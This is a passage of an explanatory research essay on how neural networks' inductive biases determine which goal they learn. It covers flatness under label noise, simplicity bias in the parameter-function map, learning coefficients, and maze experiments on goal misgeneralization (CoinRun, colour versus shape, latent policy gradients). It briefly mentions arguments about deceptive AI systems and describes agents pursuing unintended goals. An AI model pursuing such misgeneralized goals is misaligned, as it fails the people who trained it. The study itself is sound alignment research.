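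Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues show that the process approximately solves a weighted version of the Lasso, a standard method that penalizes the sum of absolute weights. Each weight's penalty factor is proportional to the average square of its input. Here the factors are 9 for the coin's weight and 1 for the edge's, so the total penalty is 9 × 1/3 = 3 for the coin-only fit and 1 for the edge-only fit. In their two-input example, the process also favors the input with the smaller scale. Their convergence theorem assumes at least two training examples, which the two-goal learner has if levels with the coin on the left and on the right count separately. The noise also has to be moderate, because if it is too strong, all the weights shrink to zero and the agent learns neither goal.

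The scales of the inputs explain why this result seems to contradict other work on label noise, which usually presents the noise as a help in finding solutions with a small norm. In one setting that Li and colleagues analyzed, every input is +1 or −1, so every weight has the same penalty and the flattest fit is also the one with the smallest l1 norm. They proved that label noise can then recover a function that uses only a few inputs, even if the weights start large. Gradient descent without noise would need far more examples from the same start. In *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), experiments with label noise similarly recovered the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths of its patterns. The two-goal learner's inputs have unequal scales, so the flattest fit and the fit with the smallest norm correspond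 to different goals.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the analysis to a broad class of models and to step sizes below the limit of 2 divided by the sharpness. They proved that training approaches a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The penalty is stronger for larger steps, noisier labels and smaller batches. As the step size approaches the limit, the penalty falls increasingly on the sharpest directions.

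Ordinary SGD with clean labels lacks this persistent push, because at a perfect fit every batch has zero error and the noise disappears. Damian and colleagues note that if SGD starts at a poor minimum with zero loss, it stays there. A squared-weight learner that had reached the coin-only fit with small steps and clean labels would therefore stay at that fit, even though the edge-only fit is three times flatter. If someone then added label noise and kept training for long enough, the learner would switch to the edge-only fit.

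## Counting the weight settings that produce each function

Flatness describes the loss around a single solution. One can also measure how much of the whole weight space produces each function. If simple functions fill most of that space, training may end at one of them whatever the details of the optimizer, because weight settings that produce other functions are rare. This idea has good experimental support, but how much space a function fills depends on the parametrization.

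### Drawing weights at random

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the parameter-function map, which maps each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. The paper uses a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. There are 128 possible combinations of input values, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists. The network can produce almost all of them.

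They drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared repeatedly, which would have had almost no chance of happening if all functions were equally common. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having a probability of about 1/(89r). By this formula, about 1% of all weight settings produce the most common function, and the rarest function is about 39 orders of magnitude less common. The second figure is an extrapolation, since 10 billion draws provide little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10 billion.

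To measure complexity, they wrote each function's answers as a string of 128 bits and applied a Lempel-Ziv compression method, which counts the new chunks found while scanning the string. All the common functions had low complexity. The string depends on the order of the inputs, which isn't a feature of the function, but they report that this has a negligible effect for simple orderings such as the numerical one they used. Other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, gave similar results. All these measures are defined in terms of the seven input bits, so a contrived enough re-encoding of the inputs, similar to "woin" and "call", could still change which functions count as simple.

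### Why common functions tend to be simple

Leonid Levin's coding theorem shows that a universal machine running random programs outputs x with probability 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor, where K is Kolmogorov complexity. A network is not a universal machine, but *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker result that covers many ordinary maps from inputs to outputs.

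Suppose we already have a description of the map. We can run it on every input and list each output with its probability P. A standard code built from this list gives each output a codeword of about 1 + log₂(1/P) bits, so an output that appears once in 1,024 draws takes about 11 bits, plus a fixed number for the instructions. Common outputs therefore have short descriptions given the map. If the map itself takes few bits to describe, they have short descriptions even without it. Dingle and colleagues approximate this as

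P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on x.

The approximation has five conditions. The map must be much simpler than its typical outputs, have many more inputs than outputs, have many outputs, and be nonlinear. Its outputs also must not be mainly pseudorandom, which would make them compress poorly even when a short program generates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. For a network, the inputs are weight settings, the outputs are whole functions, and describing the map takes little more than describing the architecture. They consider the pseudorandomness condition the least understood.

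The first condition matters in practice. Dingle and colleagues found simplicity bias in maps as different as RNA folding and a model of financial trading. But a map built from a random matrix, which takes many bits to describe, was strongly biased toward some outputs without being biased toward simple ones.

The bound is also only an upper limit, so it implies that common functions are simple, but simple functions may still be rare. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that simple but rare outputs are abundant. Even if we knew that "go right" was simpler than "get the coin", the bound wouldn't tell us whether "go right" was more common. As with the invariance theorem, the unknown constants could also be larger than the difference in complexity between the two goals.

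### Does training find the common functions?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD, a standard training method, with drawing random weights until some fit the training data. They tested whether SGD finds each function about as often as random drawing would. They trained a network a million times, from different random starting weights, to tell even from odd handwritten digits, and stopped each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 functions, or about 10^30.

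For comparison, they estimated how often each function would appear among random weight settings that fit the training images. Sampling these settings directly would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The two sets of probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other, even though the average function had a probability of only about 10^−30. Under both methods, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random-weight estimate. Results were similar for other architectures and other optimizers, including Adam, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size.

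This is strong evidence that much of the bias is in the parametrization before training begins. But it is only a correlation, and something else could be making these networks generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the bias itself in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They returned to the 128-input problem with a ten-layer network of tanh units, which map their input to a value between −1 and 1. In such networks, drawing the weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions.

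The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. When the standard deviation of the weights was 1, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^−K, so the two effects cancelled and a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. When the standard deviation was 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that random networks were nearly always complex.

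The researchers then trained both versions on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The version with the stronger bias did much better when the correct function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex. The researchers also predicted the complexity of the trained networks well by multiplying the random-weight probabilities by a term for how well functions of each complexity can fit the data.

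Widening the distribution also moves the point where gradient descent starts, which can itself change the solution, as it did in the linear models with squared weights. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) started gradient descent at a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, and training did not produce complex solutions. The starting function alone therefore doesn't explain the bias.

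### A random chord and a random weight

Drawing weights at random requires a probability distribution, and a distribution that is flat in one set of coordinates is usually not flat in another. In 1889, Joseph Bertrand illustrated the problem with chords, the straight lines that join two points on a circle. The chance that a random chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random direction and a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the disc.

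A chord is long enough when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. These midpoints cover half of the possible distances but only a quarter of the circle's area, which is why the last two answers differ. Teney and colleagues compare a network's parametrization to this choice between polar and ordinary coordinates.

The Jacobian rule gives the conversion. If w is an increasing function of v, then

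density of w = density of v × dv/dw.

Suppose w = v² and v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The density of w is then the derivative of v with respect to w, 1/(2√w), which is highest near zero. The chance that w is below 0.01 is 10%, compared with 1% if w itself were equally likely to be anywhere in that range. With many weights, the derivative is replaced by the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives.

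This changes the count in the two-goal learner, where the effective weights of the coin and the edge must add up to 1. Suppose the weights can't be negative, and consider only the perfect fits. If the distribution is uniform over the weights, 20% of the probability goes to fits that give one signal more than 90% of the total weight. If it is uniform over their square roots, the figure is 41%. In both cases, the coin has the larger weight half the time. But gradient descent on the square roots, starting from small values, gives the coin almost all the weight. So training isn't guaranteed to find functions in proportion to the space they fill, although Mingard and colleagues found such agreement in the networks they tested.

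It is also unclear which distribution over weights a forecaster should use. Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated upper limits on the test error of larger networks that classify images, using a Gaussian process to estimate how likely random weights were to fit the training data. They had to assume a variance for the random weights. After training with SGD, the variance of the actual weights was about a tenth of the assumed value. When they redid the calculation with the measured variance, the limits rose above 50%, too high to be useful. They point out that the measured variance isn't necessarily the right one to use either.

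### Networks without the usual bias

Teney and colleagues showed that the bias toward simple functions depends on components that an engineer can change. They took networks with two inputs, set their weights at random, and plotted each network's output as a grey-scale image. They then measured how quickly the image varied, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed.

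Networks with ReLU units almost always produced simple images, regardless of weight size or depth. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose sharply with both. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which let signals skip a layer, pushed all the networks towards simple functions. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, pushed them towards complex ones. The number of units in a layer did not affect complexity.

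Teney and colleagues also built a network whose parameters are the strengths and offsets of sine waves of every frequency up to a limit. With random parameters, its output contains all these frequencies equally and looks like static. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias toward simple functions. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, ordinary networks with random weights that happened to fit the training data also did well on test data. Teney and colleagues reproduced this result with a different loss, but not with the sine-wave network. The success of random weights therefore depended on how the network maps weights to functions.

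A follow-up paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), searched for better activation functions, the rules such as ReLU that turn a unit's input into its output. Each candidate function consisted of about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the candidate, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve performance on held-out data.

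For image classification, the search found little improvement over ReLU. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth curve very similar to GELU, which engineers already use. But learned activations did clearly better than ReLU when the network had to output the digit in an image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. They also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets. In modular addition, networks with learned activations reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks. Where learned activations helped, the trained networks generally computed more complex functions. ReLU's bias therefore suits some tasks much better than others, and engineers may have settled on ReLU partly because they tested so many designs on images.

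### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more precise way to count. It concerns Bayesian learning, in which one starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it on the data. The probability that a region of weight space receives after the update is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. For n training examples,

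F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the loss limit is lowered. If two regions have the same L, the one with the smaller λ eventually becomes more probable as the number of examples grows. With 10,000 examples, lowering λ by 0.25 multiplies a region's probability by about 10, ignoring smaller terms in the formula.

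As ε shrinks, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. For example, if a model has one weight w between 0 and 1 and its loss is w², the loss is at most ε when w is at most ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If we instead write w = u² and use a flat prior on u, the loss is u⁴, which is at most ε when u is at most ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. When ε is 0.0001, the weights with loss at most ε have a probability of 1% under a flat prior on w and 10% under a flat prior on u.

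Both versions have the same functions but different priors. By the Jacobian rule, a flat prior on w becomes a prior on u with density 2u, which falls to zero where the loss is lowest. With the prior converted this way, λ is 1/2 in both coordinates. If we start with a flat prior on u instead, λ is 1/4 in both.

A change of coordinates doesn't cause this problem if it is smooth and has a smooth inverse, because it stretches or shrinks small regions near the solution by a limited factor. This can change the volume but not the power of ε it scales with, so λ stays the same when the prior is transformed along with the coordinates. The substitution w = u² isn't such a change, because its inverse, the square root, is infinitely steep at zero.

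This makes the learning coefficient λ more robust than sharpness. For the single ReLU unit with loss ½(uv − 1)², rescaling the weights changed the sharpness, but λ is 1/2 at every perfect fit.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected λ to description length. They considered a message that first describes a model and then uses it to encode n data points. This message must be longer than one written by someone who already knew the true distribution of the data. They proved that if the data points are independent and the model can represent their distribution exactly, some code keeps the extra length to about λ log n. Their code gives shorter descriptions to functions that fill more of the weight space, so simplicity in this sense depends on the model's parametrization.

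They also compared estimates of λ with how far they could compress Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger estimates were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so this is a useful independent check on the estimates. It shows how much precision a model needs to keep its loss low, but not what the model will do in unfamiliar situations.

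### Inputs unlike the training data

When Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with random drawing, they counted two networks as the same function if they agreed on 100 images from the same source as the training data. By that standard, an agent that gets the coin and one that goes right are the same function. SGD and random drawing could therefore agree closely on such inputs but differ greatly on others, as SGD and Muon did when Dragutinović and colleagues tested them on images where the digit's shape and the added pixel conflicted.

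The count can include new situations, as the two-goal learner shows. We draw both weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and keep only the perfect fits. With scales of 3 for the coin and 1 for the edge, about 66% of these fits go to the coin when the two signals disagree. Swapping the scales lowers this to 34%. Gradient descent from starting weights drawn from the same bell curve gives the same percentages, because it moves the weights in only one direction and leaves the rest of their random variation unchanged. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and the original scales, nearly every fit goes to the coin. So the count can predict the goal here, but only if we know the units and the spread of the weights. The learning coefficient doesn't help predict the goal, because it is 1/2 at every perfect fit.

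For larger networks, the most relevant evidence comes from tests in which two cues agree during training and disagree afterwards. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits beside a band of colour. The correct answer was a number that rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour. They varied the complexity of the untrained networks by multiplying the input to each unit by a constant. Networks that favoured simple functions before training relied on the colour. Those with an intermediate preference learned the digits better, but accuracy on the digits fell again at higher complexity. Measuring a network's complexity before training therefore helped predict which cue it would use. The prediction was possible because colour was obviously the simpler cue, and it is much less obvious whether the coin or the right-hand end of the level is simpler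 for a CoinRun agent.

The follow-up used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either of which was enough to give the correct class. ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues could shift the networks towards either part of the image by changing the activation function. However, they found those activation functions using validation images in which only one part was informative, so the search relied on examples of which part the networks were supposed to use. With long enough training, the networks still came to rely mainly on simple features.

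A preference for simple functions may even make an unintended goal more likely. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that when a very simple solution to a hard problem does well, even on held-out data, it is probably exploiting a superficial cue that will fail under different conditions. In CoinRun, for example, "go right" passed every test until the coin moved. Anyone who predicts a goal by counting weight settings, as some arguments about deceptive AI systems do, therefore has to count the settings that produce each behavior in the new situations, using a distribution over weights that matches the actual training run.

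## Maze agents that follow colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues' work on CoinRun also included a maze experiment in which position was uninformative, so agents had to choose between an object's colour and its shape. The first results suggested that colour was the simpler cue. Later work traced much of the choice to how the images encode colour, and then found that measuring which objects a network treats as similar predicts such choices fairly well.

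### A yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. They then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there.

A simplicity bias arguably predicts this preference for colour over shape, because colour is given directly in the pixels while a network has to learn to detect shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test this idea. They first found a flaw in the original test. The software draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In a sample of levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time,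 so the agents often couldn't see the red line they seemed to be rejecting.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek switched to small mazes in which both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. Their first agent still preferred the yellow gem. Training took 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents in each setting, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and recorded which object it reached first. Agents sometimes stepped on one object on the way to the other, so reaching an object first in 80% of levels counted as a full preference. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96, so an agent with an unusual goal was easy to tell from an incompetent one.

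### The channel an agent happens to use

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to navigate. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain these differences, because none of the three lines was yellow.

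The image format explains this. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find the yellow line with either the red or the green channel, and it earns the same reward either way. The table shows what each channel contains when the background is black.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
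|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to follow colour. If the line is green instead, the agent sees both objects as equally bright and can tell them apart only by shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents then choose the line, while agents that use the red channel choose the gem. The same agent can therefore appear to follow colour in one test and shape in the other.

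On this account, red and green lines should give similar results overall. They didn't at first, probably because the textured backgrounds contained unequal amounts of the three colours. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green were much more alike. These agents split about evenly when choosing between a red and a green line. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

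An agent's choice between the red and green lines indicates which channel it uses. The researchers found that this choice accounted for 56% of the variation in agents' preference between the yellow gem and the red line (an R² of 0.56), a weaker relationship than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well. It is harder to explain why 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background split about evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem. The red line is visible in only one channel, so the researchers had expected no ambiguity.

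The two-goal learner suggests why the seed matters so much. Gradient descent leaves part of the random variation in the learner's starting weights unchanged, and when both inputs have the same scale, that variation alone determines which input gets the larger weight. Real networks aren't linear, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that a forecaster who knows the encoding but not the seed can better predict what share of agents will use each channel than which channel any single agent will use.

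### Rare goals

Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for unusual agents by training 512 of them to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and then giving each one 11 different choices between two objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines had single-channel colours. So a forecast that is right about nearly every agent from a training procedure can still be wrong about the one that somebody deploys.

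The researchers warn that an explanation of one trained model may not hold for the same model trained with a different seed, and that repeating these experiments on frontier models would be too expensive. They also note that their mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn general concepts, and that real images rarely contain such pure colours.

Seed dependence also occurs outside mazes. In *From Vision to Decision* (2026), a simulated robot received a list of targets and got the most reward by going to the nearest. Whether it favoured the first, second or third target on the list seemed to depend only on its network's random starting weights. Retraining with a lower speed limit partly corrected this. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the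 agents' choice of goals was often inexplicable.

### A network that favours shape

The finding that early goals persist, mentioned earlier, comes from a larger set of experiments by Brown and Young. Their agents learned to reach an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others switched to a second goal halfway. Some also trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward. Each of the 298 agents had its own sequence of training conditions, called a training pipeline. Brown and Young then added green and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent faced every pair 100 times.

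These choices were mostly consistent, though nothing in training required them to be. The researchers gave each object an Elo score, which is used in chess to predict results from the difference between two players' scores. Scores based on three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, ignoring near-ties. This makes it reasonable to describe an agent as valuing objects to different degrees. However, the scores come from the same agent's behaviour in other tests, so they don't yet show that we can predict what an agent will value from its training.

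In these agents, shape generally had more influence than colour, the reverse of the original maze result. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Brown and Young used a different network from Langosco and colleagues and showed each object in a square 16 pixels wide. In the largest of the original mazes, an object covered only one to four coloured pixels, so little of its shape was visible. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which caused the reversal.

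Studies of image classifiers also give little support to a fixed preference between colour and shape. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on photographic negatives, which keep an object's shape but change its colours. Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images differed greatly on the negatives. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), colour came to dominate the internal signals of a plain convolutional network, while shape overtook colour in a ResNet, a network whose connections can skip layers. Adding two irrelevant objects to the images shifted the ResNet back towards colour and texture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this kind of influence a feature's availability, as distinct from how well the feature predicts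 the right answer. It found that deeper networks are more biased by availability.

Earlier training also affected what an agent valued. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

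### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training pipeline alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten latent variables and simulates how training would change those variables.

The model describes an object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, with 1 for the features it has and 0 for the rest. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross. The latent variables form a vector w, and S is a fixed 10 × 10 matrix. The object's value to the agent is

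v = φ · Sw.

If the maze contains only one object, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With two objects, the probability of reaching each is proportional to its eᵛ, and the probability of reaching neither is proportional to 1.

Simulated training on a goal φ adjusts w to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is one half, so it stops p from going all the way to 1. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p), which equals 1 − τv because (1 − p)/p = e⁻ᵛ. The derivative of p with respect to v is p(1 − p), and the gradient of v with respect to w is Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the three gives

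∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number, so training can only move w along the direction Sᵀφ. It stops when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal's value settles at about 1.43, and the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time. Solving for the distance that w has to move gives

new w = old w + [(1/τ − φ · S(old w)) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in ten dimensions, and Sᵀφ is at right angles to it. Training therefore projects w onto the hyperplane, moving it to the nearest point, just as gradient descent took the two-goal learner to the nearest perfect fit. A second stage projects the result onto the second goal's hyperplane. (If a distractor is present, w also moves along the distractor's direction, so this simple picture no longer holds exactly.)

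This explains both effects of earlier training. A projection moves w no further than necessary, so much of the value learned in the first stage remains. An agent that already values red gives a red cross some value before the second stage begins, so w moves less and crosses gain less value.

### Measuring which goals are close

If w starts at zero, training on φ gives any other object φ′ the value

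v′ = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

The value of a new object is therefore its inner product with the training goal under the matrix SSᵀ, scaled so that the goal itself has value 1/τ. This matrix is the metric that determines which goals count as close. The agent learns to value a feature quickly if its diagonal entry is large, and the off-diagonal entries show how training on one feature affects another. The fitted diagonal entries are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. With all the fitted entries, the formula divides a goal's value between its two features as follows.

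| Training goal | Share from colour | Share from shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Black cross | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Black diamond | 0.36 | 0.64 |

If the off-diagonal entries were zero, these shares would follow the same formula as in the two-goal learner, with the diagonal entries in place of the squared input scales. The fitted model also starts every latent variable at −0.372, which makes an untrained agent slightly averse to all objects. With this starting value included, the projection predicts that an agent trained on a red cross will choose a blue cross over a red diamond about 82% of the time when it reaches either.

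The matrix S depends on an arbitrary choice of axes for the latent variables. Rotating the axes and changing S to match leaves SSᵀ the same and, apart from the effect of the starting value, doesn't alter any prediction. But invariance alone does not determine which metric to use, just as it does not determine G for the sharpness measures that need one. Brown and Young found their metric by fitting 57 numbers to the observed choices of many agents. They repeatedly simulated the training pipelines, compared the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjusted S, τ and the starting value to reduce the difference.

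They then tested the model on agents that were not used to fit it. The table shows the average prediction error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Model | New pipelines of the same kinds | Fitted to one-stage training, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
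| Ignores effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The second and third columns are the best evidence here that a learned goal is predictable. The test agents had gone through a kind of training that was absent from the model's data, yet the model's error was about half that of a uniform guess or less. Including the whole training history improved the predictions a lot, but including the order of the stages improved them only a little. Scores fitted separately to each agent's own behaviour reached an error of 0.092 using all the data, so there is still room for improvement.

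The metric applies to one network design and one training algorithm in one kind of maze. It uses colours and shapes that the researchers chose, and the matrix has no row for yellow objects. It also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it can't describe an agent that values red crosses but not red things or crosses in general. The rows for the two new shapes come entirely from tests of how trained agents treated them, so the method needs some behavioural data on a feature before it can predict anything about it. Because each pipeline had only one seed, the experiments can't show how much of the remaining error is due to chance, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest it could be considerable.

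### Changing the encoding

Training the same maze agents on re-encoded images and measuring SSᵀ again would directly test dependence on coordinates. The images could, for example, record hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. Yellow would then have its own hue, and the tie between the red and green channels would disappear. No published study appears to have done this.

Some re-encodings should make no difference on average. For example, swapping the red and blue channels throughout only renames two inputs that the untrained network treats alike. Brown and Young relied on this symmetry when they left out blue goals in the second stage, and the fitted strengths of red and blue are close, at 4.5 and 4.8. Rescaling or mixing channels may make a difference even on average.

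The evidence from image classification is mixed. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) examined which colours excite the units inside a network. When the researchers rotated every hue in the training images by 90 degrees, these colours shifted too, but to the extremes of the red-green-blue scheme nearest the rotated positions. Networks trained in a different colour scheme, LAB, still responded most to orange and red or cyan and blue, which the paper attributes to the images rather than the scheme. These experiments concern what individual units detect, so they don't show how an agent's goal would change.

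In the closest experiment on goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how the input represented a dish. In their mazes, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and in most training levels the cheese is on the dish. One input channel marks the cheese's position, and one or more identical channels mark the dish's. The extra copies add no information, and any behaviour possible with six copies is also possible with one.

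With one dish channel, agents usually learned to go to the cheese, even when only a small share of training levels separated it from the dish. With more copies of that channel, ordinary training was much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish. The two-goal learner predicts this shift, since with six dish inputs and one cheese input, all at the same scale, gradient descent from zero gives the dish 6/7 of the effective weight. Other training methods search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward and train on those more often. These methods kept finding the levels that separated the cheese from the dish, and the number of dish channels made little difference to the goals their agents learned.

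## Predicting which feature a classifier uses from code length

Brown and Young had to fit their metric to the choices of many trained agents before it could predict anything. A theory based on code length instead measures how hard each feature is to learn on its own, and predicts which one a network will use when several are available. It has worked well for small image classifiers. But when two goals both fit the data perfectly, the theory's prediction of which one a network will learn doesn't depend on the amount of training data.

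### Bits for the rule and bits for the labels

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of some images to a receiver who already has the images. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a rule for predicting labels and then uses the rule's predictions to encode the actual labels. A label to which the rule gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so accurate rules make the labels cheap. The minimum description length principle recommends the rule with the smallest total. (The argument for flat minima used the same kind of code.)

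Some uncertainty about the labels may remain whatever the rule, and it costs every rule the same. If we leave it out, the expected total for N examples is

cost of the rule + N × excess bits per label.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.10 extra bits to encode each label, while a robust rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.01 extra bits per label. The robust rule's description is 900 bits longer, but it saves 0.09 bits per label, so it gives the shorter total code after 900/0.09 = 10,000 examples. Another code might describe the robust rule in only 400 bits and the shortcut still in 100, in which case the switch would come after about 3,300 examples.

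| Examples | Shortcut | Robust rule, 1,000 bits | Robust rule, 400 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,010 | 410 |
| 5,000 | 600 | 1,050 | 450 |
| 20,000 | 2,100 | 1,200 | 600 |

With 5,000 examples, the two codes make opposite predictions. With 20,000, they agree.

To use this on a neural network, we need the number of bits it takes to describe a trained network. Prequential coding estimates that number from how fast the network learns. A sender transmits the labels one at a time, encoding each with a network trained on the labels already sent. The receiver trains an identical network as the labels arrive, and at the end can train the final network without receiving more bits. The transmission therefore conveys both the labels and the final network. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels with the final network leaves the bits needed to describe the network itself.

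For example, suppose the first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 900 take 0.4 bits each, and all later ones take 0.1 bits each. With the final network, every label would have taken 0.1 bits, so the code length of the network itself is 100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.3 = 360 bits. A rule is simple by this measure if the network can learn it from few examples.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) tested whether networks switch between features when the two-part code predicts they will. The networks classified handwritten digits as either below 5 or at least 5.

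In one experiment, the shape of the digit always gave the right answer. Colour was an easier but less reliable cue. In three quarters of the images, small digits were green and large ones red, and in the rest the colours were swapped. A rule based on colour alone is right 75% of the time, so encoding the labels with it takes at least 0.81 bits per label. As the theory predicts, the networks used colour when they had few examples and shape when they had many.

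In the other experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They also made the two colour schemes equally common, so colour alone was useless. But each image had a 32-pixel watermark on its right-hand edge, and each colour scheme had its own set of 50 watermarks. A network that memorized all 100 watermarks could identify the colour scheme and then read the label from the colour without error. The theory predicts that networks will switch away from shape as the amount of data grows. The networks' reliance on shape did peak at intermediate amounts of data, then fell as more data made them depend more on a cue that could easily fail elsewhere.

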